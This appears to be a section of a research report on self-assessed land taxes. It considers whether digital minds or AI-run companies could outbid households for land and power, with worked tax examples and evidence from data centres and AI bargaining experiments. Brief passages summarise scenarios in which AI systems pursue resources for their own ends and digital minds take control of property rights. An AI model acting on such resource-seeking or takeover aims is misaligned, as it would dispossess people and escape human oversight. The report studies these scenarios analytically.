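Under an assessed land tax, officials estimate what the land would sell for and charge a percentage of it. If their estimates are accurate, the bill is again R·τ/(r + τ). At a 2.5% rate, the same households cannot pay, first 12.5% of them, then 25%, 50% and finally all. So most of the displacement in the district comes from taxing land at its market value, whether officials or owners set that value. Greg prefers the assessed tax because nobody can force a sale as long as the owner pays, but this doesn't protect owners who can't pay.

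A tax based on officials' assessments would be gentler in some ways. Officials can let a poor household postpone its bill. If they value a house too low, the owner just pays less tax, whereas an owner who declares too low a price under the self-assessed tax can be forced to sell her house.

Under the self-assessed tax, a household short of cash can always lower its declared price and pay less. If buyers are rare, it might keep its land for years while declaring a price well below market value. Under the assessed tax, it has no such choice. Tideman and Mecherikunnel consider this a virtue of the assessed tax, because a bill that owners cannot change does not discourage useful activity. How long a household could keep its land at a low declared price depends on how quickly buyers notice (see "What fast buyers can do with a public register of prices").

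Either tax would cause trouble for people with mortgages. A new 2.5% tax takes a third off the price of land, so a family that had borrowed $240,000 to buy a $300,000 plot would owe more than its new price of $200,000. Tideman and Mecherikunnel suggest treating the lender as a part owner and sending it part of the tax bill. Under a self-assessed tax, this would also raise the highest price the family could afford to declare.

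### What the forced sale adds

An assessor estimates only what the land would sell for. If an owner under the self-assessed tax declares that figure, she can lose her home to anyone willing to pay slightly more, and she receives nothing for her attachment to it. To be safe, she has to declare the lowest price she would accept and pay tax on the extra amount too.

Suppose every household in the district values its home at $100,000 more than buyers do. Protecting that extra value costs $2,500 a year at a 2.5% tax and $7,000 at 7%. The table shows the share of households that cannot afford full protection.

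| Yearly value to buyers (R) | Assessed tax, 2.5% | Forced sale, 2.5% | Assessed tax, 7% | Forced sale, 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 12.5% | 19% | 22% | 39% |
| $30,000 | 25% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| $60,000 | 50% | 56% | 88% | 100% |
| $120,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The additional households would not necessarily lose their homes. An owner who knew exactly what the highest bidder would pay could declare a dollar more and keep her home without paying extra tax for her attachment to it. Because she doesn't know, she declares a higher value and pays more tax to reduce the risk of a forced sale. That risk is larger when buyers' bids vary widely or change quickly.

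The extra $100,000 may be the value of the building rather than sentiment, since a buyer who plans to demolish the house will pay only for the land. In Greg's example, an $80,000 house stands on land worth $10,000. A 7% tax on the land alone is $700 a year. If a buyer could take the house along with the land, the owner would have to declare $90,000 to protect both, and pay $6,300 a year. Officials could value the building separately and make the buyer pay for it, but Greg observes that officials who can do that can also value the land, which would make the forced sale unnecessary.

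Posner and Weyl compare declaring a price to choosing an insurance policy, where people who want more cover pay a higher premium. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an insurer charges less when the risk is small, whereas the tax applies one rate to everyone in a class of property. An owner whose home has a 1% chance of attracting a higher bidder in a given year pays the same rate as one whose home has a 10% chance. Fennell adds that the mother with the five-year-old could pay for years so that her child can grow up in one house, then lose it halfway through the childhood. She would receive her declared price, so her loss would depend on whether she had been able to declare enough (see "What a forced seller is paid and what the money does not replace").

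On Overcoming Bias, Hanson defends charging owners for their attachment to a property. He calls the payment a "stability rent" and compares people who object to it to polluters who would rather pollute for free, because staying put harms whoever could make better use of the property. He would return the money to pools of similar owners, so only those with above-average attachment would pay more than they got back. That would remove most of the burden in the district, where every household faces the same rise in bids.

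A commenter there replies that the charge would still move money from people who are rooted in a place to people who are not, and that the first group is probably poorer. Hanson's defence also depends on higher bidders making better use of the land. If a bidder simply has far more money, the household pays more only because he is rich, and its bill will keep rising as he gets richer.

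## Whether digital minds would be richer and want human land and energy

How long the households in the district could stay depended on R, the yearly value of a plot to the highest bidder, and on how much faster R grew than their budgets. Digital minds would raise R only if they had the money to bid and a use for the land. The calculations below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

### Why digital minds could outbid humans

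Copying software costs little. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that manufacturers could keep making computer hardware as long as the value of its output covered its cost, so the population of digital minds could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in centuries. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines an employer who trains one em (a brain emulation) for a job and then copies it a million times, spreading the cost of training over a million workers.

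Digital minds would also be cheap to run. They need hardware and electricity, but not food or ordinary housing. Shulman and Bostrom expect the hardware to cost far less than a human brain and body. In their illustration, the energy that sustains one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that rate, the energy that sustains one person could sustain 120 digital minds.

Digital minds would have a reason to keep spending because they could always buy faster hardware, whereas a very rich person eventually finds that further purchases make little difference to her life. A mind running a thousand times faster than a human lives a thousand years of its own time in one calendar year. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to at least a million times human speed. A rich digital mind would therefore still have a use for more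 electricity at a level of wealth where a human would gain little from buying more.

Most of Hanson's ems are poor, however. He expects competition between copies to push nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of an em's hardware and utilities. Poor ems could still outbid humans for land, because a bid for a plot depends on what all its occupants can pay together. If a computing hall on one house plot held 10,000 minds, and each could spare $12 a year for the site, they could offer $120,000 a year, which is enough to displace everyone in the district at either tax rate. A landlord in a crowded city likewise earns more from a block of tiny flats than from one large house. The first step of the argument therefore doesn't require digital minds to become much richer than most humans, because many poor ones could have the same effect as a few rich ones.

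### How fast land could become scarce

Today's world economy doubles about every fifteen years. In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson attributes this slow pace to a shortage of skilled workers. People can build machines quickly, he argues, but each extra machine adds less when there is nobody to run it. Factories could make brain emulations, or ems, as fast as they make machines, which would remove that limit. He concludes that an em economy might double every month, or even faster. Land and raw materials would eventually run out, but he thinks ems have "enormous room to grow" first.

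An economy growing that fast would soon reach the limits of its energy supply. The sunlight that strikes the Earth carries about eight thousand times as much energy as humanity now uses. If energy use doubled whenever the economy did, it would reach that amount after thirteen doublings, which would take almost two centuries at fifteen years each but only a little over a year at one month each. Better hardware would postpone the limit, and Hanson expects ems to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed, but halving the energy per mind would allow only one more doubling.

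Nobody has observed an economy growing this fast, so the monthly figure is best treated as one scenario among many. A commenter at Econlib defended it in 2016. He thought that everything an em needs to subsist, namely hardware, electricity, and real estate connected to a communications grid, could double monthly. Floor space perhaps could, if builders built upward, but the amount of land could not.

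Korinek and Lockwood provide a formula that shows what happens to the price of that ground. They write output as

Y = AK^γF^(1−γ),

where K is capital that people or machines can make more of, F is a fixed factor such as unimproved land, and A is productivity. In a competitive economy of this kind, the owners of F always receive the share 1 − γ of output. Suppose that land's share is 5% and that capital grows a thousandfold. Output then grows about 700-fold, and so does the rent on each acre. Land is still only 5% of costs, yet an acre costs 700 times as much to use. A worker whose pay had held steady through all this would be much worse off, because she needs somewhere to live.

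The formula assumes a particular ease of substitution between land and machines. Rents would rise by less than the formula predicts if builders could easily stack computers higher, and by more if they could not, in which case land would take a growing share of output.

Korinek and Lockwood use a different model for the later of their two stages. In the earlier stage, machines replace human workers, but humans still consume most of what the economy makes. In the later one, autonomous AI systems produce most of the value and use a growing share of resources for their own purposes. The model for this stage has one AI entity, which owns all the capital. Each period it spends part of its output on its own goals, pays tax and reinvests the rest, and its patience determines the split. If it values next year at 96% of this year, it spends 4% of output and reinvests 96%. If each unit of capital turns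 into 1.25 units over a year, then before tax the entity's capital grows by 20% a year and doubles in less than four years. Humans own nothing and live on the tax revenue (see "Who receives the tax revenue and who sets the rate").

Korinek and Lockwood suggest three ways to reach something like this:

- Ownership of AI becomes so concentrated that the few remaining owners already have all they want to consume, and the returns go back into more AI.
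- AI systems pursue resources and infrastructure as a means to whatever else they want.
- A government or charity runs the AI on humanity's behalf, in which case the entity's capital would serve human ends.

They present this as a premise for studying taxation, not as a forecast. Their model contains no land, so the AI entity buys none. If its output did need land, as in the earlier formula, rents would at first rise almost as fast as its capital. In the previous section, a 20% gap between the growth of R and the growth of budgets emptied the district in about ten years at a 2.5% tax. Growth would slow as land ran short, but probably too late for these households to stay.

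### Who could legally buy

Three kinds of buyer could be behind a bid from a very capable AI system, and the law treats them differently.

| Buyer | Who gains from the land | Can it buy in the United States in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A digital mind in its own name | The digital mind | No, and four states have ruled it out by statute |
| A company that runs AI and has human owners | Its shareholders | Yes |
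| A person who bids through an AI agent | That person | Yes |

At least nine US state legislatures have introduced or enacted laws declaring that AI systems cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Tennessee's governor signed another in April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2.

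Under newer, more detailed bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, an AI system could not marry, own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for a harm, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that Ohio's bill would also stop AI systems from managing bank accounts. Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI to include software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including learning or problem solving. An em seems to fit this definition, so a woman's emulation probably could not own the house she owned.

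None of this would stop a company from buying land, even if software chose every plot. A 2026 bill in the Missouri House of Representatives defines a "person" as a human being or any entity that state law recognises as a legal person, except an AI system, so companies would still count. A ban on AI directors would not stop these purchases either if the human directors did whatever the software advised.

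Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused a harm autonomously, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). A person whose bidding agent wronged a homeowner could therefore not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. But an ordinary purchase at the declared price would not be a legal wrong.

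So if the process began under present rules, human-owned companies would do the buying. A household that could not afford the tax would still lose its land, but the gains would go to human shareholders, whom a government can tax and who might share what they receive. A person with an AI agent is a less worrying buyer, because the agent makes her faster and better informed but not richer. She matters mainly because she can find a low price quickly (see "What fast buyers can do with a public register of prices").

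The bar on ownership by digital minds could also fall. The Regulatory Review's essay calls the bans premature and too categorical, and notes that the AI company Anthropic describes the moral status of its own model as "deeply uncertain." Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds had equal votes, they could become an overwhelming majority and control the system of property rights. A ban would then last only as long as they wanted it to. (For restrictions on the buying of land itself, see "Rules on what can be taken and who may buy".)

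### What data centres show so far

Technology companies already compete with people for land and power to run data centres. These companies have human owners, but they want the land for the same purpose as digital minds would.

One refused sale shows what the tax would have changed. According to press reports around the turn of 2026, an elderly farmer in Cumberland County, Pennsylvania, turned down about $60,000 an acre from data-centre developers for some 261 acres, or about $15.7 million. He instead sold the development rights to a land trust for a little under $2 million, so the land must remain farmland. The Department of Agriculture estimated that American farmland was worth an average of about $4,350 an acre in 2025. Land in that part of Pennsylvania costs more, but still far less than $60,000 an acre.

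The tax would have pushed the developers' bids below the actual offer, and he would have had to declare more than those bids to keep the farm. The table shows his tax bill at the actual offer and at the lower bids, using the same 5% return as before.

| | Yearly tax at 2.5% | Yearly tax at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring the offer as made ($15.7 million) | $391,500 | about $1.1 million |
| Declaring what buyers would bid once they owed the tax | $261,000 on $10.4 million | about $457,000 on $6.5 million |

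American cropland rents for about $160 an acre on average, or about $42,000 a year for a farm of this size. If the farmer had spent all of that on the tax, he could have declared a value of about $1.7 million at a 2.5% rate, or about $600,000 at 7%. At the lower rate, somebody willing to pay $10.4 million could have taken the farm for $1.7 million, about a sixth of what it was worth to them.

A single refusal is weak evidence of how much farmland computing needs in total. Newspapers report these cases because they are unusual, and most farms are far from the power lines and cables that make a site worth $60,000 an acre.

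The evidence on electricity covers far more people. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of thirteen eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions that set what power plants are paid to be available in a future year. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to about $270 for the following year. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total cost to data centres, including some that were forecast but not yet built. Utilities pass most of these costs on to their customers.

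Growing demand for electricity does not always raise prices, though. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that from 2019 to 2024, American retail prices tended to rise less in states where electricity use grew faster. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers help to pay for them. Prices seem to jump when demand grows faster than anyone can build power plants, as happened in PJM. Ems that multiplied every month would create that problem everywhere.

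Households pay these higher bills even without forced sales. The tax would also let richer buyers force the sale of the energy supply itself, because a town's solar farm, a cooperative's power station and a family's mineral rights would all be in the register alongside the houses.

### Why digital minds might leave human land alone

In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects ems to gather in a few very dense cities, leaving the rest of the Earth to humans "at least for a while." Cities stop growing today partly because of traffic, but ems would mostly meet in virtual reality, so they could pack in much more tightly. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would still need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet without noticeable delays. A circle 15 kilometres across covers about 177 square kilometres, roughly three times the area of Manhattan.

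If he is right, ems would never bid on most human homes, but many would bid on the few inside the new cities. Early em cities would probably start near existing factories, power lines and cables, which means near people. The whole problem might therefore fall on a few million people, who would at least have somewhere else to live.

**Deserts, sea and space.** Deserts have plenty of sun and few residents, the sea is good for cooling, and space has far more energy than either. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. Shulman and Bostrom rely on this abundance when they compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to digital minds, and giving humans 0.01% and digital minds the rest. They argue that the last option could be at least 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would create so much wealth.

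That works only if the resources extend beyond the Earth. An even split of 0.01% of the Earth's land would give each person less than two square metres. But 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times what reaches the Earth, so humans could keep the whole planet and stay well within their share. Digital minds with access to space would have little need for human land.

Distance is a greater obstacle for fast minds than for slow ones. A signal takes about three milliseconds to travel to a satellite 500 kilometres up and back, which would feel like three seconds to a mind running a thousand times faster than a human. A reply from the Moon would seem to take 43 minutes. Physical travel would feel much slower, and Hanson thinks this would strongly discourage such ems from going into space. Computing that can tolerate delays could still move to a desert or into orbit, but the minds that most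 need to talk to each other would stay on the most crowded land.

Land is a tiny part of a data centre's cost. If a large one costs $30 billion, mostly for chips, and occupies 1,000 acres at $60,000 an acre, the land costs $60 million, or 0.2% of the total. Digital minds could therefore grow a great deal without needing much land.

But the same figure means that land prices would hardly discourage them. If the land cost fifty times as much, at $3 million an acre, it would add less than 10% to the total cost. A company that preferred one particular site, for its power connection or its neighbours, would pay that rather than move somewhere much worse. Low land costs are a good reason to expect digital minds to buy few plots, but they don't show that a household could outbid them for one.

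Hanson expects humans to lose their jobs and live off investments, much as retired people do now. Their share of total wealth would fall, but the amount they owned would rise quickly. If the economy grew a thousandfold and humans kept a tenth of it, they would be a hundred times richer on average and could afford a lot of tax on their homes.

The average could hide large differences between households. Hanson advises people to move their assets away from wages before the change comes, but many households have no assets to move. Even those with investments would fall behind if they spent a larger share of their returns than digital minds did. If capital earned 20% a year, and digital minds reinvested all of their returns while a human household reinvested half, then after twenty years the digital minds would have about 38 times their original wealth and the household less than 7 times. If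 R rose as fast as digital wealth, and household budgets rose with household wealth, then after about sixteen years half the district could no longer afford a 2.5% tax and would have to move, despite being far richer than today.

### Which facts would decide

The price of electricity is one of the easiest to check. If an acre of solar panels produces about 36 kilowatts on average over the year, a quarter-acre house plot would produce about 78,000 kilowatt-hours a year. The table shows how much a buyer would have to earn on each kilowatt-hour, after paying for the panels, for the plot to be worth as much to him as in the previous section's district.

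| Yearly value of the plot (R) | Needed per kilowatt-hour, after costs |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 19 cents |
| $30,000 | 38 cents |
| $60,000 | 77 cents |
| $120,000 | $1.53 |

Large industrial customers in the United States mostly pay less than 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before subtracting the cost of the panels. At today's electricity prices nobody would demolish a house to put up solar panels, and even tripling those prices would not make it worthwhile in most of the district. Farms are much more exposed, because a buyer who cleared only one cent per kilowatt-hour would earn about $3,100 a year from an acre, nearly twenty times the average rent for cropland. Digital minds short of energy would therefore want fields long before they wanted suburbs, and most people might first notice them through food prices.

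Homes would be at risk sooner if digital minds valued closeness as much as Hanson expects, because a plot's value would then come from its neighbours rather than its sunshine. Whether companies cluster their computing or scatter it is evidence of how large this risk is. If they are content to build in remote places with cheap power, homes in cities are at less risk. If they pay large premiums to be near other data centres, for example to cut delays, people would lose the plots around those sites.

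How widely ownership is spread matters as much as either. The same rise in R could affect households very differently, depending on whether most people held shares in the companies that were bidding, or only a house and a wage. Hanson's rich human retirees and Korinek and Lockwood's humans who own nothing are both possible, and technical facts about computers don't determine which outcome occurs.

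Timing could matter more than all of these factors. A shortage of power or building sites might last only until someone built enough capacity in the desert, perhaps a few years. But a household would have to pay the higher tax as long as bids stayed high, and it might run out of money and lose its home just before they fell.

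## What fast buyers can do with a public register of prices

A household could lose its home even while it still had the money to keep it, because a buyer watching the register may notice before the owner does that the plot has become more valuable. The worked examples below are this reference's own, and their figures are invented.

### From search to possession

A buyer would start by searching the register. Posner and Weyl describe a developer who draws a shape on a map and immediately sees the total price of the land inside it. He could compare several sites this way, or have a program find the cheapest, without any of the owners knowing, because the prices are already public. The register would also hide the buyer's identity. Posner and Weyl like this because sellers could no longer discriminate by race or sex, but it would also keep neighbours from noticing that one buyer had bought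 half the street.

Most people would search the register only when they wanted something. Software could continuously compare every declared price in a country with its own estimate of the property's value, and buy whatever was priced far enough below it. The tax depends on such buyers to some extent. Posner and Weyl point out that an owner and the only likely buyer might agree on a low declared price and share the tax they saved. If thousands of strangers were also watching the price, the owner would risk having to sell to one of them at that low price.

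Once he has found a plot, the buyer can freeze its price for an inspection. Posner and Weyl leave the exact fee and the length of the freeze to future research, but they suggest a fee of 1%, which would make a freeze a cheap way to speculate. Suppose a buyer pays $2,000 to freeze the price of a $200,000 house for a month, with no plan to inspect it. If news during that month makes the house worth $500,000, he buys it at the old price, even if the owner heard the news first. Otherwise he lets the freeze lapse. He comes out ahead on average if the chance of such news is better than 1 in 150, and he could freeze the price of every house along a likely railway route.

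If he does buy, he pays the declared price and the owner has a few months to leave.

### Out-of-date prices

A fast enough buyer doesn't need the freeze. Suppose an owner has declared $200,000 for her house, and a company announces a project nearby that makes it worth $500,000. If she raises her price to $500,000 before anyone buys, she keeps the $300,000 gain even if she then has to sell. If a buyer acts first, he gets the house for $200,000 and the gain is his.

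The owner's chance of correcting her price before a buyer acts depends on how often she checks it. If she checks every 30 days and a buyer needs a week to act, her chance is 7 in 30. The table shows the buyer's chance of acting first, assuming that somebody is watching and that she always corrects the price when she checks.

| Owner checks her price | Buyer needs a week | Buyer needs an hour | Buyer needs a minute |
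|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once a month | 77% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Once a day | 0% | 96% | 99.9% |
| Once an hour | 0% | 0% | 98% |

Checking daily would protect her completely from human buyers who took a week to decide, but it would be almost useless against software that took an hour.

The buyer's speed mostly determines who gets the $300,000 and benefits society very little. The owner would have heard the news within days anyway, and the house could then have gone to the same buyer for the same use.

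She also bears the losses when values fall. If the announcement had made the house worth $100,000, nobody would have bought it at $200,000, and she would have owed tax on the old price until she lowered it. An owner who posts a price in effect gives everyone else an option to buy at that price, which they will use only when it suits them, and she pays tax on the price as well.

An owner who instantly raises her price from $200,000 to $500,000 still has to pay more tax. Her yearly bill rises from $5,000 to $12,500 at a 2.5% tax, and from $14,000 to $35,000 at 7%. If she can spend only $10,000 a year on the tax, the highest price she can afford to declare at the lower rate is $400,000, so a buyer can still take the house for $100,000 less than it is worth.

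Or she could declare $500,000 all along, in case there is news. This would cost her an extra $7,500 a year at the 2.5% rate, which is worth paying only if the chance of losing $300,000 to a faster buyer is more than 2.5% a year. It would be a waste of money in a quiet town, but if the economy doubled every few years and news like this arrived constantly, she and all her neighbours would probably need the margin.

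*Self-Funding Harberger Taxes*, an essay about applying the tax to copyrights, lists constant price updates and the risk of a buyout at any time among its drawbacks. Posner and Weyl reply to this kind of worry that people already make hard calculations about pensions and mortgages, and that small errors in a declared price would do little harm. That is true when errors are small and buyers are few, but a sudden jump in a property's value leaves its declared price far too low, and fast buyers would notice at once.

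They take the problem more seriously for company shares, which change in value throughout the day. They suggest that the register could process purchases and price changes only once a day. If it handled the owners' changes first, a buyer who needed a minute would have no advantage over one who needed a day. This would help an owner who checks daily, but an owner who checks once a month would still be too late 97% of the time.

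Some designers want buyers to race. *Unihedge* (Corn and Rožman, 2021) proposes a prediction market, where people bet on future events, that uses the tax. Traders own "lots", each of which covers a range of prices that an asset might reach in a given period. They declare a price for each lot and pay tax on it into a pool, and the owner of the lot that covers the actual price takes the whole pool. Corn and Rožman want a trader who hears news to buy the right lot immediately at its old price, because the profit encourages people to bring information to the market early. That seems reasonable for traders, who chose to take part, but someone who owns a house under the tax has to take part just to have somewhere to live.

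### How fast automated buyers already are

Automated buyers already race for internet domain names whose owners have stopped paying for them. The registry for .com names deletes tens of thousands of lapsed names a day, mostly within about an hour, and the first person to request a deleted name gets it. Lauinger, Buyukkayhan and colleagues (2018), in *From Deletion to Re-Registration in Zero Seconds*, followed 4.6 million of these names over eight weeks. Buyers took 9.5% of them with a delay of zero seconds. In *Game of Registrars*, more than half of the .org names re-registered on the day of deletion were taken within a single span of 30 seconds.

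The order of deletion looks random in the registry's public list, but Lauinger and colleagues found that it closely follows the time of each name's last update. The specialist services that catch lapsed names seem to know this too, and to keep it secret. Three of these services control 75% of all the accreditations that allow a firm to register names, because more accreditations let them send more requests. Some of their registrars succeed in only 0.05% of their attempts. The accreditations cost millions of dollars, and that spending mainly determines which service gets a name first. Customers pay the services two to ten times the normal price.

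These names had no owner trying to update a price, so the figures measure only how quickly buyers can act. Nobody bought nearly nine in ten of the deleted names that day either, presumably because hardly anyone wanted them. Land would be different if digital minds could use almost any plot.

People use names on the Ethereum blockchain in place of long account numbers, and others can buy a name once it lapses. *Panning for gold.eth* (Muzammil, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that these buyers preferred names linked to accounts with high incomes. It also identified 2,633 payments sent by mistake to a name's new owner, worth thousands of dollars each on average. The buyers used public records to learn about the previous owners. They would learn more from a register of declared prices, since a household that declares a price far below its neighbours' often can't afford the tax on a higher one.

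The same naming system also tried a rule that makes speed less valuable. In August 2020 it began charging a premium on newly released names that fell to zero over about four weeks. Anyone who badly wanted a name could pay extra early on, without having to be the fastest. According to *Ethereum Name Service* (2021), people registered 389 names this way, 44 of them on the first day. Registrations then jumped around the end of the month as the premium ran out, so there was still some rush for the names that nobody had wanted to pay extra for. (For rules of this kind under the tax, see "Rules on what can be taken and who may buy".)

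### Buying many plots at once

Speed is even more useful to someone who needs many plots. Suppose that twenty neighbours have each declared $400,000, and that the whole block is worth $12 million to a buyer who can clear it. If he bought the plots one by one, the remaining owners would soon guess his plan and raise their prices, and the last owner could ask for most of the buyer's $4 million gain. A program could buy all twenty in the same second for $8 million, before any owner had time to raise a price.

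Posner and Weyl present this as the end of the holdout problem. It does end the problem for the buyer, who also keeps the whole gain. If the households had shared that gain, each would have received $200,000.

Owners who expected such a purchase would declare higher prices in advance. Adding $200,000 to a declared price costs $5,000 a year at a 2.5% tax, so it makes sense if the chance of a purchase is above 2.5% a year. But one owner's price makes little difference to whether the buyer goes ahead, so each owner is tempted to add more than that, and together they could easily push the total above $12 million. Posner and Weyl see a similar weakness in the tax on company shares. They say that when one person's price hardly affects the outcome, the tax works well only if its rate is almost exactly right. The developer's map therefore solves the holdout problem mainly because he keeps his plans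 secret.

Posner and Weyl's example of a triptych, a painting in three panels, illustrates why owners need to be able to use a single entry for items that are worth more together. Each panel alone is worth $1 million to its owner, but the set is worth $10 million. If she had to price the panels separately, she would need a high price on each, because losing one would break up the set. Posner and Weyl put that price at $9 million per panel, or $27 million in total. (By their figures, $8 million would be enough, since she would still have two panels worth $1 million each.) At a tax rate of 2.5%, she would owe $675,000 a year, and a buyer who valued the triptych at $11 million would not buy it. With a single entry at $10 million, she would owe $250,000 a year, and he could buy it.

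A household would want to list its house, its well and the strip of land that leads to the road under a single price. Otherwise a buyer could force a sale of the well alone for a few thousand dollars and charge the family for water. The buyer would then have to declare a price for the well, but he could afford the tax on a high one.

Posner and Weyl also let owners charge more per item as a buyer takes more. In their example, the owner of two bottles of a rare wine asks $15,000 for one and $120,000 for both, and pays tax on the $120,000. A farmer could use the same rule to sell one field cheaply without letting a buyer take the whole farm at that rate.

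If an owner lists everything she has as one entry and sets the price too low, a raider can buy everything and resell the pieces at a profit. Software that can value each piece separately would be good at finding such bundles.

### Time to move out

Posner and Weyl's few months' notice would spare a family from leaving overnight, but it doesn't change the price. Letting an owner reserve an interval of up to a year or two also doesn't change the price, because a buyer can still claim the property at the current price and wait. Buyers also get a last chance to take it before the interval begins. After a claim, the owner keeps paying tax on the sale price until she leaves, and the buyer is not allowed to pay her to leave sooner.

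Suppose the owner of the $200,000 house reserves two years from the start of January, and the news arrives at the end of February. A buyer claims the house that minute. She can stay for another 22 months, paying about $9,200 in tax at a 2.5% rate. She then leaves with $200,000, in a district where similar houses cost $500,000.

The delay reduces the buyer's gain. If he pays immediately, could earn 5% a year elsewhere, and expects the house to be worth $500,000 when he gets it, his gain falls from $300,000 to about $257,000. At 20%, it falls to about $158,000, and a five-year wait would reduce it to almost nothing. Long intervals might therefore discourage digital minds that could earn very high returns elsewhere, unless land prices were rising just as fast. With intervals of one or two years, most large errors in a declared price would still be worth exploiting.

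### Software that sets the owner's price

Owners could use software too. Posner and Weyl expect outside firms to offer programs that recommend a price or set a default one. For shares, they think owners would need real-time advice and automatic updates. A program that checked the news every minute would put a homeowner on nearly equal terms with the buyers in the table.

A program that sets an owner's price would still lack information that only the buyer has. It can react to a public announcement, but it can't detect that somebody has just decided to build on her street. She would also have to let it raise her tax bill, up to some limit, without asking her, or it would lose time waiting for her answer. And if a million households used the same program, one mistake would underprice a million homes, and buyers could force the sale of thousands of them before anyone corrected it.

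A household's software may also not be as good as a rich buyer's. Several recent experiments in which AI agents bargain on someone's behalf offer indirect evidence. Nobody bargains over a forced sale, but bargaining and self-assessment both involve setting a good asking price.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four runs, each person's agent had an even chance of being Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer, when the median price was $12. Part of the advantage came from the opening price. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. Instructions to bargain hard made no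 statistically significant difference.

People rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. This was a small pilot among volunteers from one company, but it suggests that a household with weak pricing software might not realise that its software was weak.

Other studies also mostly found that the stronger model does better. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger models got better deals on both sides, and the choice of model mattered more for the seller than for the buyer. That is bad for owners, who are always the sellers in a forced sale. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models bargained with simulated suppliers. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, captured 81% of the available bargaining range, and the weakest, Kimi K2.6, 60%. The choice of model made about four times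 as much difference as the supplier's style of bargaining.

The exceptions come from experiments that changed the conditions. In *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025), results improved with the model's capability under the researchers' own method but varied unpredictably with model size under two others. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), where models bargained over supply contracts, a more capable buyer did not necessarily win more. When there was more profit to divide, the smaller OpenAI models shifted towards splits that favoured the buyer, while the flagship model's split stayed fairly stable. A rich buyer might therefore gain less from a better model than the other experiments suggest.

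An owner's agent might also do badly after the sale, when it has to find her another home. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which AI assistants chose between offers from businesses. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the quickest businesses a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In one scenario, even GPT-4.1, which spread its choices most widely, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Someone with three months to move who left the search to such an agent could easily end up with the first house it was offered.

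## What a forced seller is paid and what the money does not replace

Whether a forced sale leaves an owner better or worse off depends on how her declared price compares with her acceptance price, the least she would willingly sell for. Suppose the tax is 2.5% and her acceptance price is $400,000. A sale at a declared price of $500,000 leaves her $100,000 better off, and a sale at $400,000 just compensates her for the house. But if she can pay only $5,000 a year in tax, she can declare no more than $200,000, and a sale at that price leaves her $200,000 worse off by her own valuation.

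Her acceptance price already allows for the cost of moving, the neighbours she will miss and the tax she will no longer owe. Nobody else knows what it is, however. The register would show three ordinary sales at prices the owners had named, and officials could not tell which seller had lost. (The worked examples in this section are this reference's own, with invented figures, unless a source is named.)

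### Where the price makes up for the loss

Posner and Weyl expect attachments to become rarer, since someone who gets around by Uber or Zipcar has no car to grow fond of. They think the declared price can account for those that remain. Some readers worried that a rich person could torment a poorer enemy by forcing her to sell her jewellery. Posner and Weyl answer that heirlooms should have a very low tax rate, because it would rarely be efficient for them to change hands. An owner could then declare a high price and pay little tax. If the enemy bought an heirloom anyway, she would receive the price she had set, and he would have done her no more harm than a buyer does today by paying what a seller asks. They leave any remaining abuse to the courts, which already deal with fences built only to annoy a neighbour.

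This seems right for small possessions. If the tax rate were 0.1%, an owner who would not sell her grandmother's ring for less than $100,000 could declare that price and pay $100 a year in tax. An enemy who wanted to take the ring from her would have to pay $100,000 for something a jeweller might buy for $5,000.

The defence fails for the owner with $5,000 a year to spend on the tax. Suppose ordinary buyers would pay only $180,000 for her house, so her declared price of $200,000 has kept them away. An enemy can still pay the $200,000 and take a home worth $400,000 to her, without the consent he would need under ordinary ownership. She may buy it back at the price he then declares, so to keep it he has to declare more than she can raise. Declaring $300,000 would cost him $7,500 a year in tax.

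A right to postpone the tax would reduce her loss. In *Why we need a green land value tax*, Muellbauer (2023) proposes one for households with valuable land and little cash. The state would take a share of the property in place of the unpaid tax and collect it when the property changes hands. Under a similar rule, she could declare $400,000, pay half of the $10,000 bill and give up 1.25% of the house each year. A forced sale after ten years would bring her $350,000.

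Cowen's Marginal Revolution post raises the separate problem of time. He imagines someone whose eighty possessions make up a life plan. She can list them as one bundle, but the bundle cannot include her skills and plans, and after a sale she may not have time to replace what took decades to build. In theory, a high enough declared price covers this loss too, but owners would then pay heavy tax each year for that protection, and a seventy-five-year-old owner may feel that no price she could afford to declare would be enough.

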